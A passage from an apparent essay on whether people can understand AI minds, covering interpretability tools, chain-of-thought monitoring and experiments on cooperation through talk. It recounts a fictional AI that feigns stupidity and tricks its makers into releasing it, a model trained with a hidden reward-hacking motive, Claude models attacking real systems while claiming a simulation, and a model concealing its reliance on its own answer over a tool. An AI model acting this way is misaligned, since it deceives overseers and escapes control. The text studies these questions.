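This seems right for an AI that defeats people by understanding them, and language models have long shown some of the necessary skill. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (Bonard, 2024) describes a conversation in which Adrien asks whether Joe brought beer to a party and Pauline answers, "He forgot his wallet." Asked what Pauline meant, an early version of ChatGPT correctly replied that Joe probably hadn't brought any.

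But the argument shows only that the AI could address people, not that people could understand the AI. Davidson set aside cases in which translation works better in one direction than the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes one such case in his story *That Alien Message* (2008).

In the story, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. After a month and a half, astronomers have received a grid of 4,194,304 bits (32 × 512 × 256). Humans in the story have an average IQ of 140, and they have ten years to study each grid before the next one arrives. They infer that the grids show objects in a five-dimensional space, and they correct their theory of how the objects move as more grids arrive. Millennia later, they notice tentacled creatures making signs, apparently to teach them the word "rock".

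The humans stand for an AI, and they live in a simulation whose makers stand for us. The makers are slower and less intelligent than the humans. Three days for the makers are half a billion years for the humans, or about 1,900 years per second. Without the makers ever suspecting anything, the humans pretend to be stupid, persuade the makers to give them internet access and trick one maker into mixing some vials, which produces tiny machines that the humans control.

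Yudkowsky wants to show how much a mind could learn from very little data. One bit of evidence can, on average, at best halve the remaining possibilities, so 20 such bits can pick out one possibility in a million. Each grid has more than four million bits, although many are redundant. Lem set a similar puzzle in *His Master's Voice* and had his scientists fail. Neither work of fiction is evidence about real minds, but comparing them suggests what might make a message easier to decode. Yudkowsky's humans can test each theory on the next grid, and the grids' makers want to be understood, whereas Lem's scientists have only one repeating message. An AI trained on human text starts with large advantages over both groups.

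### Predicting people without talking to them

One mind can predict and steer another without sharing any concepts with it, as a person with a lamp can with a moth. Bonard explains a related distinction from the philosopher Paul Grice. Suppose Ludo secretly leaves Merel's handkerchief at the scene of a murder, and a detective concludes that Merel is guilty. Ludo has changed the detective's mind, but in Grice's strict sense he hasn't communicated, because he has hidden his intention. He would have communicated if he had thrown the handkerchief down in front of the detective to answer the question of who did it. An AI might similarly be very good at changing people's beliefs by planting evidence and still be unable to explain what it wanted.

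A mind beyond all translation seems possible if it only performs simple tricks, but less so if it can outwit people in many unfamiliar situations. To predict what a woman will do when someone tells her that a bridge is unsafe, an AI needs some way of keeping track of bridges, danger and what she believes, even if it divides them up strangely. The better its predictions, the more of our concepts it probably has in some form. Any failure to translate is therefore more likely to come from concepts that the AI has and people lack.

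The capability argument also doesn't cover systems that do harm without outwitting anybody. The trading programs in the Flash Crash didn't need to model what people thought, and a virus can do harm without modeling anything. Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers an AI that far exceeds people at some kinds of engineering but understands the world less well in other ways. It might rapidly release an organism that killed everyone, perhaps by accident, even if it couldn't keep itself running for a year afterwards. Such an AI might be unable to explain intelligibly what it was doing.

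### Ants with human servants

Conitzer is mainly concerned with an AI that people can instruct and that wants to obey. He supposes that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, as ants understand it, and describes the results in short memoirs by those humans.

In the first, humans build bridges for their ant colony and spear anteaters with deep satisfaction. When the ants start dying of a disease, the humans do nothing useful, because nobody has directed them to study the world. In the second, humans have more freedom and have worked out that they can get more satisfaction by farming anteaters, releasing them next to the colonies and killing them, sometimes too late. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, since they have no concept of an anteater farm, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

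Tighter rules bring other failures. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food and predators are, but can't explain what an infection is. Humans limited to actions that ants would recognise can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but may not develop a treatment for the fungus. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some ants should travel at close to the speed of light. The question may not have an answer, because an ant that understood physics would no longer be much like an ant.

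Grace's ants could have worked for people but had no way to receive simple instructions. Conitzer's ants can give simple instructions, but they can't express the options that matter most. No one in these memoirs is hostile or has to lie, but better translation of the ants' existing concepts still wouldn't save them.

The comparison may be too pessimistic about people. Unlike ants, people can refer to things they don't understand, so they can give instructions such as "Stop whatever is killing us" or "Don't do anything we might regret". They took medicines for centuries before anybody knew how they worked. Conitzer considers whether people, with enough effort and help, could follow whatever a superintelligent AI discovered. He doubts it, and points out that after a century physicists still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum physics. But they calculate with the theory very successfully,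 so the example also gives some support to the more optimistic view. Still, a general instruction leaves the AI to decide which cases it covers. "Don't do anything we might regret" would prevent the equivalent of an anteater farm only if the AI could tell that people would regret it, and people might never find out enough to correct a mistake.

### Which barriers remain

Of the five barriers to communication, the lack of a channel is the one a dangerous AI is least likely to face. An AI that can black out a city can also flash the city's lights in Morse code, and almost any other way of doing damage at a distance could carry a signal. But the channel might run only one way, because an AI can affect people without being able to detect anything they say.

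An AI that understands people well can learn their language, so the lack of a shared one shouldn't last. It could be permanent if the AI has no model of people. Even a code that people could eventually break might hide an AI's plans long enough for it to carry them out. If a capable AI encrypted its messages to hide them from people, the underlying problem would be its unwillingness to communicate.

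Davidson gives reason to doubt that people could ever recognise a mind that shared none of their concepts, but he allows for local gaps between their concepts and its own. Even a small gap could keep people from understanding the one thing they needed to know, such as why the AI was about to close a port.

Capability does not remove the other two barriers, speech that nobody can believe and unwillingness to speak, and it probably makes both worse. The better an AI understands people, the more convincingly it can lie to them, and the better it can judge when to say nothing. Inability to talk is therefore unlikely to make a varelse of an AI that can outwit people. Systems that know nothing about people are more likely to be varelse for that reason, and the useful precautions against them are the ones people already take against faulty machines and infectious diseases.

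## How much of a present AI's thinking can be put into human words

Today's language models are odd candidates for varelse, since they answer in fluent sentences. Anything lost in translation would be in the activations behind those sentences. In 2026 researchers became much better at turning activations into words, and they can now give some estimate of how much of the content those words capture, though the estimate depends heavily on how they measure it.

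### The character and the creature

How much a chatbot's sentences reveal depends partly on what produces them. Developers first train a model to continue text of every kind, then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that the model learns to simulate many characters in the first stage, and that the second stage selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, someone who talks to a chatbot is dealing with something like a character in a story the model is writing, and can reason about that character roughly as they would about a person. Marks and his co-authors also suggest adding good AI characters to the training text, so that the model has better ones to draw on.

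A rival account is named after the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. In this account, the underlying network is itself an agent that plays the Assistant as an actor plays a part. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), the persona paper treats this view as one extreme in a range of hypotheses and accepts that such an agent's psychology and goals could be alien or inscrutable.

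If the persona account is right, a misaligned model is one whose training has produced a bad character, and people have a lot of practice at understanding bad characters. If the shoggoth account is right, people can question the Assistant for years and learn only about the role the model is playing. A sincere character and a good actor would give the same answers, so it is hard to tell from conversation which account is right, and the evidence has to come from the model's activations.

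### Maps that agree street by street

We might expect machine concepts to be familiar partly because machines and humans form concepts about the same world. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models tend towards the same internal picture of the world as they become more capable, even if one learned from text and another from photographs.

Researchers can test whether two models represent things similarly by comparing the distances between activations within each model. If both models give "cat" and "dog" similar activations and "lorry" a very different one, they relate these things in a similar way, even if the numbers differ. Comparing the activations number by number wouldn't work, because the two models may use lists of different lengths and put different things in each place.

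These comparisons are flawed because the usual measures of similarity are affected by model size. Pierucci and colleagues report that when Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for this, the evidence that models converge on one overall picture became substantially weaker, but the models still matched on which things are each other's closest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The models are a little like two maps of a city that show the same shops on every street but arrange the districts differently.

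Agreement of this local kind is useful to a translator. Quine's linguist needs the speaker to treat one rabbit much like another, even if the speaker has a different theory of animals. However, the comparison is between one model and another. Two models could agree because both have learned a distinction that no human makes, and people would find both equally puzzling.

Pierucci and colleagues describe a neural network that arranges odorous molecules on a learned map. The map also predicts how the smell receptors, nerves and behaviour of distantly related animal species respond. People find smells hard to name, so the network and the animals seem to share distinctions for which humans have few words. But humans may still be able to grasp them.

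### From numbers to sentences and back

The most direct attempt at translation so far is the *natural language autoencoder*, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Nobody has a list of correct translations to train a translator on, so the researchers checked whether a translation could be turned back into the original, much as one might test a French version of a recipe by having somebody else translate it back into English.

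The method uses three copies of the model under study:

1. One copy reads ordinary text, and the researchers record its activation at a particular word.
2. A second copy, the verbalizer, receives only that activation and writes a few short passages describing it.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, receives only those passages and tries to produce the original list of numbers.
4. A program measures the distance between the two lists. Training then adjusts the verbalizer towards descriptions that lead to a smaller distance, and the reconstructor towards better guesses.

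The researchers score a reconstruction by comparing its squared error with the error from guessing the average activation every time. If the guess has an error of 10 and the reconstruction has an error of 3, the text accounts for 70 per cent of the variation. Their finished translators reached between 60 and 80 per cent.

The 70 per cent figure measures variation in the numbers, not the share of a model's thoughts that people can now read. A large movement in the numbers may reflect something dull, such as list formatting, while a small one may determine what the model does next. Even a perfect reconstruction would not prove that the text was true, because the text only has to carry information between the two copies.

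In some early runs, the verbalizer drifted into garbled text while its scores kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained it to imitate plain English summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. The verbalizer sounds human because of this initial training, which brought its score to between 30 and 40 per cent before the main training began. Afterwards, the researchers paraphrased its explanations, shuffled them and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. The reconstructions must therefore depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

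### Changing the rabbit to a mouse

A better test of an explanation is whether editing it changes what the model does. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". Before the model had written anything, the explanation of its activation mentioned a rabbit. In that explanation, the researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, the carrot with cheese and "habit" with "house". They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the rhyme on the new theme, for instance with a "ferocious mouse", though some results were clumsy.

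Another experiment avoids the objection that the edit simply fed the model the word "mouse". The researchers asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always answered with an even number. When they edited the explanations so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit had added no odd number to the text. This is good evidence that the explanations captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour was brittle, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

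Researchers also used the method to find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or Arabic. The explanations showed that the model had represented the user as a foreigner well before it answered, in one case before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers then searched the training data and found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. It's hard to see how they could have found this out by questioning the model.

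But many of the details in the explanations are false. For a passage about Korean dynastic records, the verbalizer's explanation included a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about particulars, and claims repeated at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Researchers can check such claims against the model's input text, but claims about what the model believes or intends are harder to check and may have different error rates. The researchers therefore look for confirmation from other methods before fully trusting an explanation.

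Anthropic also tried the method on a model it had deliberately trained to have a hidden motive. The model put chocolate into recipes and had dozens of other odd habits, all because it had learned to score well on a flawed grading system. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI investigator with the translator discovered the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of its attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent with other tools. The translator clearly helped, but the investigator still failed in most attempts.

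The computation required is another obstacle. The verbalizer writes about 500 word pieces for every activation it reads, so fully translating a 10,000-piece conversation at just one layer of the network would take about 5 million word pieces.

### Words the model is ready to use

The *Jacobian lens* is a simpler tool that gives single words instead of descriptions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes how it finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in each number of an activation would alter the score of every word in the vocabulary. They average the results over a thousand prompts to capture a general tendency rather than the peculiarities of one sentence.

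A toy example with two numbers shows how the lens works. Suppose raising the first number by 1 raises the score of "orange" by 3 on average and the score of "wall" by 0.5, while raising the second by 1 leaves "orange" unchanged and raises "wall" by 1. For an activation of (2, 1), "orange" then scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6 and "wall" scores 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. The lens lists "orange" first, even if the model is in the middle of a sentence about a wall.

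In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about an old painting on a wall. The lens gave "orange" when the model was halfway through the word "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens gave "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one. None of these words appeared in the copied sentence. In another experiment, the model silently chose a sport, and the lens gave "soccer". The researchers replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby one, and the model then named rugby as the sport it had been thinking of.

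The paper uses the term *J-space* for the part of an activation that the lens can express in a small set of words. About 25 words are active in it at a time, and it never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. For a single concept, typically only 6 or 7 per cent of the model's representation lies inside the J-space. When the researchers swapped only this part of one concept's representation for that of another, the new concept entered the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

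A small part of the computation seems to control what the model can report, and this part also matters for reasoning. When researchers heavily suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently, judge whether a review was favourable and answer multiple-choice questions. But it could hardly solve problems that required it to find one fact silently and use it to look up another. In Anthropic's example, once France is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

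The results are mixed on the choice between the character and the creature. After assistant training, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appear in the J-space while the model is still reading the user's message, as we would expect if the Assistant's point of view had spread into the model's private computation. But suppressing the J-space took the feeling out of the model's descriptions of other people's experiences as well as its own, so the J-space doesn't belong to the Assistant alone. A thorough enough actor or a novelist might produce both results.

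### What the words leave out

The verbalizer accounts for up to 80 per cent of the variation and the lens for at most 10, because they measure different things. The lens is limited to about 25 single words, whereas the verbalizer can write that a quotation has just opened, that the style is formal and that the sentence needs a verb. What the lens misses is largely grammar and bookkeeping of this sort. A model may be unable to report such things about itself, but a person examining it from outside can describe them. Similarly, most people use the grammar of their own language correctly, but few can explain it.

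Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire goes much further. Cammarata argues that researchers can already understand most of the individual units, or neurons, in large models. In preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B, reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, about 90 per cent of what Cammarata calls neuron poles had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent made no sense yet. (A pole is one of the two directions, positive and negative, in which a neuron can be active.)

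Cammarata gives two examples of neurons that seemed to respond to alien categories but were responding to ordinary ones that nobody had recognised. For years researchers had puzzled over a neuron in an image model that reacted to both cats and cars. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and saw that they all contained a V shape. Another neuron, in a leading language model, reacted to the letters "pr", to apparent gibberish in web addresses and to some Bengali. When the gibberish was decoded, it turned out to contain "pr" words.

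Mowshowitz thinks the work is important, but that some of the excitement about it was excessive and that it doesn't mean interpretability will soon be solved. That seems right. Someone could know what every neuron does and still not understand what the network as a whole is doing, just as a reader can know every word in a contract and still miss what they are agreeing to.

Researchers who use these methods for safety work now have more immediate goals. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work, but now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because people may become less able to catch problems by reading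 what a model writes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would help directly.

The tools are improving quickly, though. Within months of the original Jacobian lens, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described a version that sorts activations into groups and ignores the groups that give noisy readings. It is better than the original at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

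### Lessons for grandmasters

All of these methods look for concepts that people already have. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), by Lisa Schut and colleagues, describes an attempt to teach people chess concepts they lacked, drawn from DeepMind's AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so its concepts need not match those of human players.

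The researchers compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for directions in its activations that separated the two. They kept only concepts that were teachable and new. They tested whether a concept was teachable by seeing if another program played better after learning from examples of it, and counted it as new if the patterns in human games didn't already account for it. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts. The grandmasters first tried to solve some of the positions themselves, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and then did better on new positions of the same kind.

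The result is encouraging because people learned concepts from a program that had learned nothing from people. They learned from examples, without having a name for what they were learning, which is how Cappelen and Dever thought people might come to use a word like "gloobish". But only four people took part, and a strong player might improve at any set of puzzles after some practice. Chess is also a favourable case, because the program and the players share the same board and the same rules for who has won, and the players had spent their lives on the game. An AI that managed a power grid or designed proteins would have fewer such experts to teach, and they might not have time to learn.

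### Reasoning on the page

Recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a *chain of thought*. If this text recorded the whole computation, nobody would need to translate activations. But the text may become unreadable, or it may stay readable and fail to reflect what the model is doing.

A present AI's thinking is still mostly readable, with some strange passages. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports a study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo of models including o3. Words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers" appeared far more often than they should, in senses that were hard to determine. A likely reason is that developers reward a model mainly for correct answers, which doesn't require it to use words in their usual senses.

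Older experiments with simple programs show where this could lead. Lee, Cho and Kiela, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, took programs that had learned to communicate in human language and trained them further with rewards for completing a task. The programs still communicated successfully, but their language drifted away from human language unless the researchers added constraints to prevent this.

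There is good evidence that, at least on arithmetic word problems, a model's written reasoning is part of the calculation and not an explanation added afterwards. When the researchers suppressed the J-space in Sonnet 4.5, it became much worse at problems it had to answer immediately. It held up far better when it could write out the steps, presumably because it could read the intermediate results from the text instead of keeping them in its activations.

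A model's written reasoning can also be a poor guide to its thinking. In 2026 Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude models attacked other people's systems on the real internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulated network, but a faulty set-up gave them internet access. Pierucci and colleagues recount that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, even as the evidence against this grew. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably end the attacks, although one would expect it to. Anthropic withdrew its earlier interpretation and warned against inferring what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone. Its analysis of the activations gave weak evidence that in some cases the written statements were more confident than the model's internal state.

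A smaller example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how such a mismatch can arise without any intent to deceive. They asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculator tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. It had worked out the answer in its activations before it used the tool, and it relied on that answer. A reader of the conversation would have assumed that 491 came from the tool.

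Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much more capably than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So the share of a model's thinking that people can simply read appears to be shrinking, while the tools for reading the rest are improving.

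Developers could speed this up by dropping the words. In 2024 researchers at Meta built a small experimental system called Coconut, which could feed an activation back in as its next input without first choosing a word. On some logic problems it did better than a model that wrote out its steps, apparently because one activation could keep several possible next steps open at once. The method is attractive because a choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces carries at most about 17 bits of information, while an activation of 5,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 80,000 bits, though much of that may be redundant. Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra both still write a chain of thought. If leading models stopped doing so, people would have to depend on translators like the verbalizer, which invent details.

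### Distinctions without a name

Most of the concepts researchers have found in models with these tools so far are familiar, such as rabbits, Russian speakers and unfinished sentences. *Xeno-Interpretability* gives two possible explanations, that models contain little else or that researchers mostly search for things they can name. To find out whether a model represents honesty, for example, researchers collect honest and dishonest statements and look for a difference in the activations. They would never run this search for a distinction that no human had thought of.

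The paper calls the distinctions that a model represents and uses *M*, and those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts *H*. The xeno-representations, *X*, are the distinctions in *M* that are not in *H*. An arbitrary pattern in the numbers that has no effect doesn't count, because the model doesn't use it.

Pierucci and colleagues give an example of what a concept with no exact human word might be like. Suppose the same pattern appeared in a model when it read a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in a piece of music, an exception that changed the meaning of a law, and a late branch in a computer program that altered its result. People would say that each of these upsets an expectation. But the pattern might respond to something more specific, which these cases share and other upset expectations lack. "Surprise" would then be only a rough translation.

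To find a pattern that people can't put into words, researchers would have to look for patterns in the model first and interpret them later. The paper requires three kinds of evidence: the pattern recurs reliably across different inputs, changing it changes what the model does, and attempts to describe it keep failing or disagreeing while the pattern itself stays the same.

The second test is intervention. Researchers strengthen the pattern, or replace it with a neutral one, and measure a specific result, such as how often the model refuses a request. For comparison, they then make equally large changes in random directions, because any big enough disturbance will alter a model's behaviour. They should also find the pattern in one set of data and test it on another, because anyone who tries a thousand patterns will find a few that seem to work by luck.

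The paper suggests weighing the results with a *Bayes factor*. This is the probability of the results if the pattern has an effect of its own, divided by their probability if any disturbance would have had the same effect. If these probabilities are 0.20 and 0.01, the factor is 20. Someone who had thought it 10 per cent likely that the pattern mattered should now think it about 69 per cent likely.

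Even a large factor shows only that the pattern does something, not that people lack a concept for it. The cat-and-car neuron was easy to find but hard to explain until somebody noticed the V. When no human concept seems to fit a pattern, it may always be that nobody has thought of the right one yet. Another difficulty is that when a grandmaster learns one of AlphaZero's concepts, as in the chess study, that concept presumably leaves *X*. The border of *X* therefore moves as people learn, like Card's line between raman and varelse.

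### What the counting argument proves

*Xeno-Interpretability* also gives a mathematical argument that there is plenty of room for *X*. A distinction here is a way of sorting a network's possible states into two groups, those that have some property and those that don't. A network of three on-off switches has 8 possible states (2 × 2 × 2), which can be sorted into two groups in 2⁸ = 256 ways. With twenty switches, there are 1,048,576 states, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 to the power of 1,048,576.

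People describe things with finite strings of symbols. If we treat activations as exact real numbers, there are infinitely many possible states, and Cantor's theorem shows that there are more ways of sorting them than there are finite descriptions. Some of these distinctions therefore have no description. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of states is finite and one could describe any distinction by listing the states on one side of it, but the list would usually be impractically long. For the twenty switches, descriptions of up to a million bits would cover far less than a trillionth of the distinctions.

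This is correct, but we learn very little about AI from it, because the same argument applies to a pack of cards. There are about 8 × 10⁶⁷ ways to order 52 cards, and nearly all the ways of dividing those orders into two groups would take longer than a human lifetime to describe. Yet card players manage with groupings that are easy to describe, such as flushes and pairs. Indescribable distinctions can exist without anyone or anything using them. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and say that only experiments can show which distinctions a trained model has.

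Another reason the argument from Cantor's theorem fails is that every distinction a trained network uses has a finite description. A trained network is a finite list of settings and a procedure for using them, and it makes every distinction by running that procedure. We can therefore describe any distinction it uses by giving the relevant part of the network and a rule such as "the states for which this number comes out above 0.5". No real network could use the distinctions that Cantor's theorem shows to be indescribable. A xeno-representation would have a description, just as the bank in Cappelen and Dever's story could show Lucie every number behind her credit score, but people would lack a description short and familiar enough to understand.

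That leaves the question to experiment, and so far no one has confirmed a xeno-representation. All the paper's examples are hypothetical, and it says the incidents with Claude are not evidence of one. Because most methods look for familiar concepts, the absence of cases is only weak evidence that xeno-representations don't exist. It is stronger evidence when researchers start from the network and then work out what each part does, as Cammarata did with the neurons of Qwen3-32B. The 2 to 4 per cent of neurons that still made no sense would be a good place to look, though some may be noise, or another V.

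If somebody did confirm a case, people could still monitor the pattern and intervene on it without knowing what it meant. The test by intervention already requires them to locate the pattern, measure it and turn it up or down, so they could set off an alarm whenever it became active or suppress it to see whether some dangerous behaviour stopped. But they would have trouble predicting which new situations would activate it.

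## Whether talking makes parties cooperate: the experiments

Most people who hope that conversation with an AI will help assume that parties who can talk cooperate more than parties who can't. Researchers have tested this on people since the 1950s and have recently begun testing it on people playing games with AI systems. Talking makes people cooperate much more. Theory doesn't fully explain why, and the explanations that best fit the results may not apply to machines.

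### People talking to people

Most of these experiments use a *social dilemma*, a game like the prisoner's dilemma in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 35 years of published experiments and found that a model of pure self-interest usually failed to predict what people did. The model was least accurate about the effects of language. It predicts that non-binding talk makes no difference to selfish players, but such talk raised cooperation significantly.

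*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of how communication affects cooperation. The usual measure, *d*, is the difference in average cooperation between players who could communicate and those who couldn't, divided by the typical spread within a group. Overall, *d* was 1.01. If cooperation follows a bell curve, this means the average player who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84 per cent of those who couldn't. *d* was 1.21 (89 per cent) for face-to-face discussion, but only 0.46 (68 per cent) for written messages. Whether people talked before a repeated game or during it made no clear difference.

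Most people talk to AI systems through text, so it matters what talking face to face adds. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) found that it raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attribute about 74 per cent of this, or some 41 points, to people working out whether their partner was the cooperative type and acting accordingly. This is discouraging for conversations with an AI, because a lifetime's practice at judging other people would be little help with an alien mind, and a developer can give a machine a warm voice whatever its goals are.

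### Where talk should help, and where it does

The arithmetic in the first section implies that cheap talk should be useless in a prisoner's dilemma played once but can help in a stag hunt. The game theorist Robert Aumann had doubts even about the stag hunt. Suppose two stag hunters get 5 each, two hare hunters get 1 each, and if the players choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. A player who has decided on the hare still wants the other to choose the stag, so players will say "stag" whichever animal they plan to hunt, and the message carries no information. In the first section's version, a hare is worth 3 either way, so a hare hunter has no reason to lie. Small changes in the payoffs can therefore determine whether a message should be believed.

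In experiments, communication has consistently improved coordination in stag hunts, but more of it isn't always better. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) compared one-way with two-way messages. In games where one choice was simply safer, as the hare is, two-way messages always led to the best outcome for both players, while one-way messages sometimes failed to. In games that also offered a cooperative strategy, one-way messages helped, but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures. An example from the economist Gary Charness suggests one way a second message can interfere with coordination. Two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. If only one can send a message, they will easily meet at that person's choice. If both send a message at the same moment, they may name different events.

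The results for social dilemmas fit the theory less well. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, analysed 2,340 cooperation rates from prisoner's dilemmas and similar group games, with 229,528 participants. Of the nine features they examined, communication and sanctions raised cooperation most. They also scored each game for how closely the players' interests agreed. The score is what a player gains when everyone cooperates rather than defects, divided by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma in the first section scores (3 − 1)/(5 − 0) = 0.4.

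*Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* estimates that communication in a game with that score multiplies the odds of cooperating by about 1.8, which would raise a cooperation rate of 40 per cent to 55. In a milder dilemma that scores 0.8, the rate would rise from 40 per cent to only 48. Talk therefore seemed to help more where the temptation to defect was greater, although theory predicts that it should have no effect there. This pattern is uncertain because it was no longer statistically clear in studies where everybody played against a real person, but there is no sign of the opposite pattern.

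The most likely explanation is that the payoff table omits many people's dislike of breaking a promise. If cheating somebody who has kept their word feels as bad as losing 2.5 points, the 5 for a lone defector is worth only 2.5, less than the 3 for cooperating. The game then becomes a stag hunt, and talking helps because it lets people make promises they don't want to break. An AI may not have this discomfort, even if it can write "I promise".

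### A machine with a phrase book

Programs that aren't language models can also benefit from talking. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) started with a program that chose among several strategies and dropped those that seemed unable to earn its target payoff. It soon learned to cooperate with copies of itself. When it played people, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds, and people did no better with each other.

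The researchers then gave the program a fixed list of things to say. Its messages described the strategy it was following, and it favoured strategies that fitted its partner's last proposal. In the final study, 66 volunteers played three games without being told whether their partner was human, and many could not tell. Messaging doubled the share of rounds with mutual cooperation, both when people played each other and when they played the program.

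Two copies of the program that exchanged no messages cooperated as often as two people who could talk. The program rarely stopped cooperating once it had started. Many people did, almost always to their own loss, and a good number also broke their word. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had been as loyal and honest as the program, pairs of them would have done nearly as well as pairs of talking programs. Talk seems partly to make up for unreliability, so a predictable machine that can't talk might need talk less than a person does.

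An early version of the program could speak but could not respond to what people said. It still earned substantially more by talking when it had to share a set of blocks with a person, so even one-way speech has some value. But all these messages were informative because the engineers had tied them to the program's plans. A misaligned AI could use the same phrases when they don't reflect what it plans to do.

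### One chat with GPT-5.2

In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people in two British university laboratories each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Most knew they were playing against the language model GPT-5.2. In each round, each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got 0. After every round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average.

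When the game is repeated, talk can help even a selfish player, because the choice between strategies can become a stag hunt. Suppose each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Two players of the second kind can expect 150 points each, and two constant defectors 85 each. If the two kinds meet, the defector expects 105 and the other 68. Each player therefore does best by matching the partner's strategy, and should start by cooperating if they think there is more than a 27 per cent chance that the partner will do the same.

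The table gives the percentage of rounds in which both sides cooperated.

| Partner and chat | First three games | Last three games | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 34 | 52 | 45 |
| AI, one chat before each game | 79 | 83 | 81 |
| AI, chat before every round | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| Human, chat before every round | 65 | 70 | 69 |

People cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of rounds without chat and 84 per cent with one chat per game. Further chats added less than a percentage point. Anwar and Georgalos note that an earlier study of pairs of people found a rise of 53 percentage points from one conversation, and a further gain from additional conversations.

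The AI behaved almost the same with or without chat. Without chat, it opened with cooperation in at least 98 per cent of games, while only 50 to 65 per cent of people did. When cooperation broke down in these silent games, the person had defected first 99.6 per cent of the time. So people who couldn't talk to the AI distrusted a partner that was almost certain to cooperate, and a single conversation removed that distrust in most of them. Some people learned to trust it without talking, since cooperation without chat rose over the seven games. One weakness is that the chats with the AI took place at Lancaster and the silent games at Birmingham, though the two groups of students were similar.

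Players who said they would cooperate if the other player did kept their word in 94 to 98 per cent of the cases where it applied. Players who threatened to punish defection followed through only half the time when the other player defected. An AI that took human threats literally would therefore often expect punishment that didn't happen.

### Agreements with strangers

The players may have kept those promises because they had a continuing relationship to protect. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 Chinese students played ten prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner, so they had no such relationship. Both sides sent two messages before choosing. Some students played each other, and the rest played GPT-4 agents that the researchers had told to be cooperative, selfish or fair. Fair meant giving weight to both players'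 results, but slightly more to the agent's own.

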